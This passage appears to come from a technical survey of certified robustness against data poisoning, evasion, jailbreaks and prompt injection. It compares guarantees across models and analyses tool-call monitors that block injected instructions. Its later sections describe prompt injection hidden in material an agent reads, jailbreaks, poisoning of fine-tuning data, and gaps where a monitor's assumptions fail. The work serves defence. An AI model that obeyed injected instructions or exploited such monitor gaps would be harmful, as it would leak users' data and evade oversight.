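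Conversely, if half of all clean training sets tolerated 500 replacements, clean training would mislabel the image less than once in 30 billion draws. Strong guarantees are therefore possible for easy predictions but not for borderline ones. Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments fit this pattern, since gradient matching succeeded more often on images that clean networks frequently mislabelled during training.

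A guarantee for borderline predictions also cannot cover a fixed percentage of poison at every training-set size. If the chance of a mistake stays at 1%, the 303 replacements that are enough for 10,000 examples make up 3% of the data, but the corresponding share for 100 million examples is 0.03%. The guarantee can cover a fixed percentage as the training set grows only if the extra data also makes mistakes much rarer.

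For evasion, the equivalent limits are firm only where we know the distribution of the inputs. A classifier with 1% error on standard normal inputs can be robust to changes of length 4.65 on at most 1% of them. For photographs, nobody has proved a comparable limit close to what current classifiers achieve, so the failures of these classifiers under attack don't show that a robust classifier is impossible.

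## What lets a robustness claim carry over to another model

When a developer replaces one network with another, the theorem behind a robustness claim often still applies, and the procedure for computing a certificate often still runs. However, the procedure rarely produces the same number for the new network.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* applies the same partition-aggregation certificate to three language models, with different results. For each model, the researchers split a collection of human preference judgements into 20 parts, fine-tuned a copy of the model on each part, and had the copies vote on every token of a response. With up to 9 changes to the data, the first token provably stayed the same for 45.5% of prompts with OLMo-1B, 22.5% with Qwen1.5-4B and 9.6% with Gemma2-2B.

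These certified figures don't rank the models by robustness. Gemma2-2B was the hardest of the three to poison with a published attack. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded at most 13.3% of the time on a single Gemma model, compared with up to 48.9% on OLMo and 40.5% on Qwen. The certified figures also depend on how the votes are combined. A voting rule with a run-off raised them to 62.0%, 53.9% and 42.4%, and narrowed the gap between OLMo and Gemma from 36 points to 20.

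### Four levels of coverage

Robustness guarantees range in scope from a single trained network to every learner of a certain kind. Changing the architecture shows how much of each guarantee still holds.

| The guarantee covers | Example | After a change of architecture |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | a verifier's result for a trained network | The theorem holds if the verifier can handle the new layers, but evaluators have to run it again. |
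| One training algorithm on one data set | abstract gradient training | The theorem holds for the new network, but the bounds on its weights start from scratch. |
| Any base learner inside a fixed wrapper | partition aggregation, randomised smoothing | The theorem and the procedure carry over unchanged, but the votes differ. |
| A class of predictors over a class of distributions | robustly-reliable learners | The limit carries over too, as long as the class stays the same. |

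When a guarantee covers one set of weights, retraining alone can greatly change the share of inputs certified. De Palma's two networks had the same architecture, but the verifier certified 1.2% of images for one and 64.4% for the other. When the guarantee comes from a fixed wrapper, the number of changes tolerated depends on the votes, so a 30–12 vote tolerates 8 changes and a 24–18 vote tolerates only 2.

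Wider coverage usually means a weaker guarantee. Partition aggregation, for instance, has to allow for the most fragile base learner.

### Predictions with a guarantee of correctness

Most poisoning certificates guarantee only that a label won't change, a standard that a program that always answers "no" meets against any amount of poison. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, the learner returns a label and a corruption budget $\eta$ for each input $x$. The label must be correct if the attacker corrupted at most a fraction $\eta$ of the training data and the true labelling rule belongs to a chosen class $\mathcal{H}$. The learner may also decline to give a guarantee.

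Suppose $\mathcal{H}$ contains every rule of the form "positive above some cut-off", and the learner receives 1,000 examples. The best rule that labels $x$ positive contradicts 4 of the examples, and the best rule that labels it negative contradicts 35. The learner answers "positive" with a budget of 34 examples.

To see why this is safe, suppose the correct label were negative. The true rule would then contradict at least 35 of the examples received. But it contradicts no clean example, so the attacker must have corrupted at least 35. In general, if $\epsilon_y$ is the lowest error on the received data among rules that give $x$ the label $y$, and there are $m$ examples, the budget is

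$$\eta = \max\{\epsilon_0, \epsilon_1\} - \frac{1}{m}.$$

If $\epsilon_0 = \epsilon_1$, the learner gives no guarantee. We can find each $\epsilon_y$ by adding $m+1$ copies of $x$ with the label $y$ to the data and searching for the rule with the fewest errors. The best rule always agrees with the copies because there are so many of them.

An attacker can't make this learner give a false guarantee, but could try to stop it from giving one. When the attacker may corrupt 10 of the 1,000 examples, the learner can always guarantee its answer on $x$ if every rule that differs from the true one on at most 20 clean training examples gives $x$ the same label. The plausible rules contradict at most 10 of the received examples, so they contradict at most 20 of the clean ones and therefore agree on $x$.

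No other learner can do better. Suppose some rule in $\mathcal{H}$ differs from the true one on 20 training examples and also on $x$. The attacker changes the labels of 10 of those 20 examples to match the false rule. The same data could have arisen if the false rule were true and the attacker had changed the other 10 labels, so a learner that guaranteed either label for $x$ would be wrong in one of the two cases.

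This limit depends on $\mathcal{H}$, the data and the budget. A different training method or architecture can't improve on it unless the developer assumes that the true rule belongs to a smaller class.

For linear classifiers on data spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, the researchers calculate that the learner can guarantee its answer on at least a share $1-\pi\sqrt{d}\,(2\eta+\epsilon)$ of inputs, where $\epsilon$ allows for sampling error. With 1% poison, $\epsilon=0.1\%$ and $d=9$, that is 80%. From 230 dimensions upwards the formula gives zero or less, and a small MNIST picture already has 784. (The true share may be higher, since the formula is only a lower bound.)

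The weak point is the assumption that the true rule lies in $\mathcal{H}$. A larger class makes this assumption more plausible but reduces the guarantees. If $\mathcal{H}$ consists of neural networks large enough to fit all the training data together with either label for $x$, then $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ are both zero and the learner can never give a guarantee.

Neural networks also lack an exact method for finding the rule with the fewest errors. If ordinary training misses a good rule for the losing label, the calculated budget will be too large, just as a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for linear classifiers on a broad family of bell-shaped distributions, provided the examples the attacker may corrupt are chosen at random. It also extends the theory to classes without a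 perfect rule. In that setting, a guaranteed prediction can be wrong, but only on inputs where every low-error rule in the class is also wrong.

### One bound for sampling error, poisoning and evasion

A model can also do well under attack on its training images and much worse on new ones. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) reports a replication in which ordinary adversarial training's error on attacked test images fell to 46.8%, then rose to 53.9% as training continued. The paper's own method, *holistic robust* training, minimises a bound that covers this sampling error as well as poisoning and evasion.

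Here is how the bound works when the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise:

1. Apply the most damaging permitted alteration to each training example. Suppose the model then gets 5% of them wrong.
2. Allow for up to 10% poison. In the worst case, the model fits all the poisoned examples well but would have failed on the clean examples they replaced. Counting another 10% as errors gives 15%.
3. Allow for an unlucky sample by considering every distribution within a distance $r$ of the one from step 2. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With $r=0.01$, the bound rises to about 20.5%.

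Write $L_{\text{HR}}(\theta)$ for this bound at weights $\theta$, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta)$ for the loss on attacked test data. With $n$ training examples,

$$\Pr\big[L_{\text{HR}}(\theta) \ge L_{\text{test}}(\theta)\ \text{for all } \theta\big] \;\ge\; 1 - \left(\frac{4}{\delta}\right)^{m(\delta)} e^{-rn}.$$

Here $\delta$ is a safety margin between the attacker's real limits and those used in the bound, and $m(\delta)$ is the number of balls of radius $\delta$ needed to cover the space of possible examples. The formula doesn't depend on the number of weights, so the theorem carries over to any architecture.

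$m(\delta)$ can be enormous. Suppose each input is a single number between 0 and 1, with $\delta=0.05$ and $r=0.01$. Ten intervals cover the space, and about 4,800 examples reduce the failure probability to 1%. With two numbers per input, there are 100 squares, and we need about 44,000 examples for the same probability. For 784 pixels, the same calculation gives $10^{784}$ cubes. Real pictures fill only a tiny part of that space, but nobody knows how many cubes would cover them, so we can't calculate the failure probability for image data.

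The training code also departs from the theorem. In step 1, it runs projected gradient descent rather than finding the most damaging alteration. In step 2, it uses the highest loss in the current batch, while the theorem uses the highest loss over all possible examples. Both shortcuts can only lower the result, so the computed loss may be below the true bound. An evaluator could fix the first problem after training with interval bound propagation, which never underestimates the loss.

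In experiments on a quarter of CIFAR-10 with 10% of labels flipped at random, the method had a 36.6% error rate under a gradient attack, compared with 45.2% for adversarial training combined with partition aggregation. This is good evidence that the method resists those particular attacks, but it isn't a certificate. The researchers also chose the allowance for poison by validation, which doesn't ensure that the allowance exceeds the real amount of poison.

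### What a transferable claim needs

These problems suggest five requirements for a claim that someone can apply to a different model:

1. The budget uses units that don't refer to the model, such as training examples or brightness steps. A limit on how far an input may move in a network's internal features means something different for each network.
2. The list of permitted changes is complete. "Ten poisoned examples" leaves open whether the attacker may also delete examples or alter the test input.
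3. Someone can check the assumptions. A developer can't find out by inspecting photographs whether the true labelling rule belongs to $\mathcal{H}$.
4. Someone can compute the constants. The lethal dose conjecture leaves out a constant factor, and the combined bound depends on an unknown number of balls.
5. The proof covers the code as it runs, including its approximations and rounding.

Published claims often fall short of this standard. *PromptArmor* (2025) describes a defence against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The defence uses a second language model to find and remove the instructions. The paper's introduction calls the defence "robust against adaptive attacks specifically designed to circumvent it". The table compares this claim with a statement based on Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 certificate.

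| | Typical claim | Claim that meets the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The defence is robust against adaptive attacks. | For at least half of the test images, the vote provably keeps its label. |
| Budget | not stated | up to 9 insertions or deletions in a training set of 50,000 images |
| Permitted changes | whatever the tested attacks did | any images with any labels, chosen with full knowledge of the system, but no changes to test images or code |
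| Assumptions | Future attacks will be no stronger than the tested ones. | The content of an example alone decides its part, and the same part always produces the same base model. |
| Constants | none | none beyond the vote counts |
| Code as run | tested, without a proof | The proof allows any repeatable base learner, so rounding errors are harmless if they are repeatable. |
| Another model | Test it again. | The theorem still holds, but the votes need a new count. |

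Repeatability takes some care because a graphics processor can give different results for different batch sizes. The right-hand claim is also much more limited, since it covers only 9 images out of 50,000 and doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct. *PromptArmor* addresses a problem for which nobody has an equally complete statement.

### Why language models are hard to specify

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that security problems are much harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. Turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog changes the correct label, so an attack on a classifier is only interesting if the picture still shows a cat. Researchers therefore limit the change to each pixel. But a chatbot shouldn't explain how to build a bomb, whatever the user types. The attacker doesn't have to stay close to an original prompt, so there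 is no natural limit on how much the prompt can change.

An attacker can use role play, very long prompts or a conversation with many turns, but not every prompt that produces harmful text is a meaningful attack. For example, if a user supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the output reveals no new weakness. Rando and colleagues know of no general rule for deciding which prompts should count as meaningful attacks.

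A certificate also needs a precisely stated outcome, but whether an output is harmful is a matter of judgement, which researchers often leave to another language model. Many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can score almost perfectly and still let through everything the judge misses.

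Poisoning budgets have a similar problem, because web text contains so many copies and near-copies that it is unclear what counts as one training example. Results can be hard to compare even when success is easy to define, as with an agent that sends an unauthorised email. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that studies of prompt injection use different agents, attacks and success criteria, and concludes that they show only a partial reduction in risk.

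Rando and colleagues discuss the objection that these problems only look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. They accept that attacks on loosely defined problems are worth publishing when the potential harm is clear. But for scientific understanding, they recommend studying formally defined sub-problems, as image research did with limits on pixel changes. Some researchers have followed this approach and proved narrower properties of language models and agents.

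### What the certificates for language models prove

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of randomised smoothing to certify predictions against changes that preserve a prompt's meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms. An instruction added by an attacker changes the prompt's meaning, so the certificate does not cover it. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies models against random changes that preserve meaning, which is useful for ordinary variation in how people write but does not protect against someone who picks the worst change.

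SmoothLLM defends against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It runs the model on many randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), it was the first defence with a formal certificate against jailbreaks. The certificate assumes that an attack always stops working once at least $k$ of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* replaces this with a weaker assumption, that the attack rarely works after $k$ changes. Both assumptions are about the attack, so a defender can't enforce them. Neither guarantee covers a jailbreak that works in many different wordings.

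For poisoning, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* distinguishes *stability*, which means that no token changes, from *validity*, which means that the model doesn't produce a listed harmful phrase. Stability is very demanding for free text. With 20 parts and up to 9 changes to the data, the provably stable beginning of a response averaged half a token or less on all three models under a plain vote, and between about 0.8 and 1.3 tokens with the run-off. Validity doesn't require judging whether a response is harmful, because the defender lists the harmful phrases in advance. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover attacks that make the model express the same thing in other words.

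Calls to software tools suit this approach better because an agent has a fixed set of tools. The researchers split 50,000 examples covering 150 tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on each. For at least half of the test cases, an attacker would have to change 249 examples or more to induce a different valid call, which is close to the maximum that can be guaranteed with 500 votes. But the models chose the correct tool only 67% of the time, and the certificate also protects wrong choices. It covers only the fine-tuning data, so poison in the original training of the shared base model could affect all 500 models at once. Labelling one request took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

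The guarantee that depends least on the model concerns prompt injection. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) considers agents that fix a plan from the user's request before they read anything untrusted. A separate program, the monitor, allows or blocks each tool call. Dongol compares such an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted material. The agent is *relatively secure* if, whenever an attacker can use an injection to distinguish two possible values of the user's data, some input to the reference agent would also let the attacker distinguish them.

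Suppose the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent reads untrusted material, and never restores those tools. Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that any plan is then relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. The proof doesn't refer to the language model's weights, so the whole result still holds if a developer swaps the model, as long as each injection causes a single call and the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance. The result doesn't cover a model whose schedule depends on the user's secrets.

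Relative security covers only leaks, so an injection that makes the agent do something harmful without revealing data doesn't violate it. A monitor that blocks every call satisfies it trivially. Some leaks are also allowed. Suppose the reference agent tells anyone whether their guess at a secret number is right, and an injection makes the real agent reveal the number itself. The real agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two possible numbers, some guess to the reference agent would tell them apart. Dongol points this out and defines a stricter version in which the reference agent's inputs can't depend on the secret.

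The theorem also relies on seven assumptions about the software around the model. For example, every tool call must go through the monitor, and the attacker must not see which calls the monitor refuses. These assumptions fail if the agent carries memory from one session to the next or uses a browser that the monitor doesn't control. Engineers can inspect that software, but nobody can confirm from a language model's weights that it will ignore every injection.
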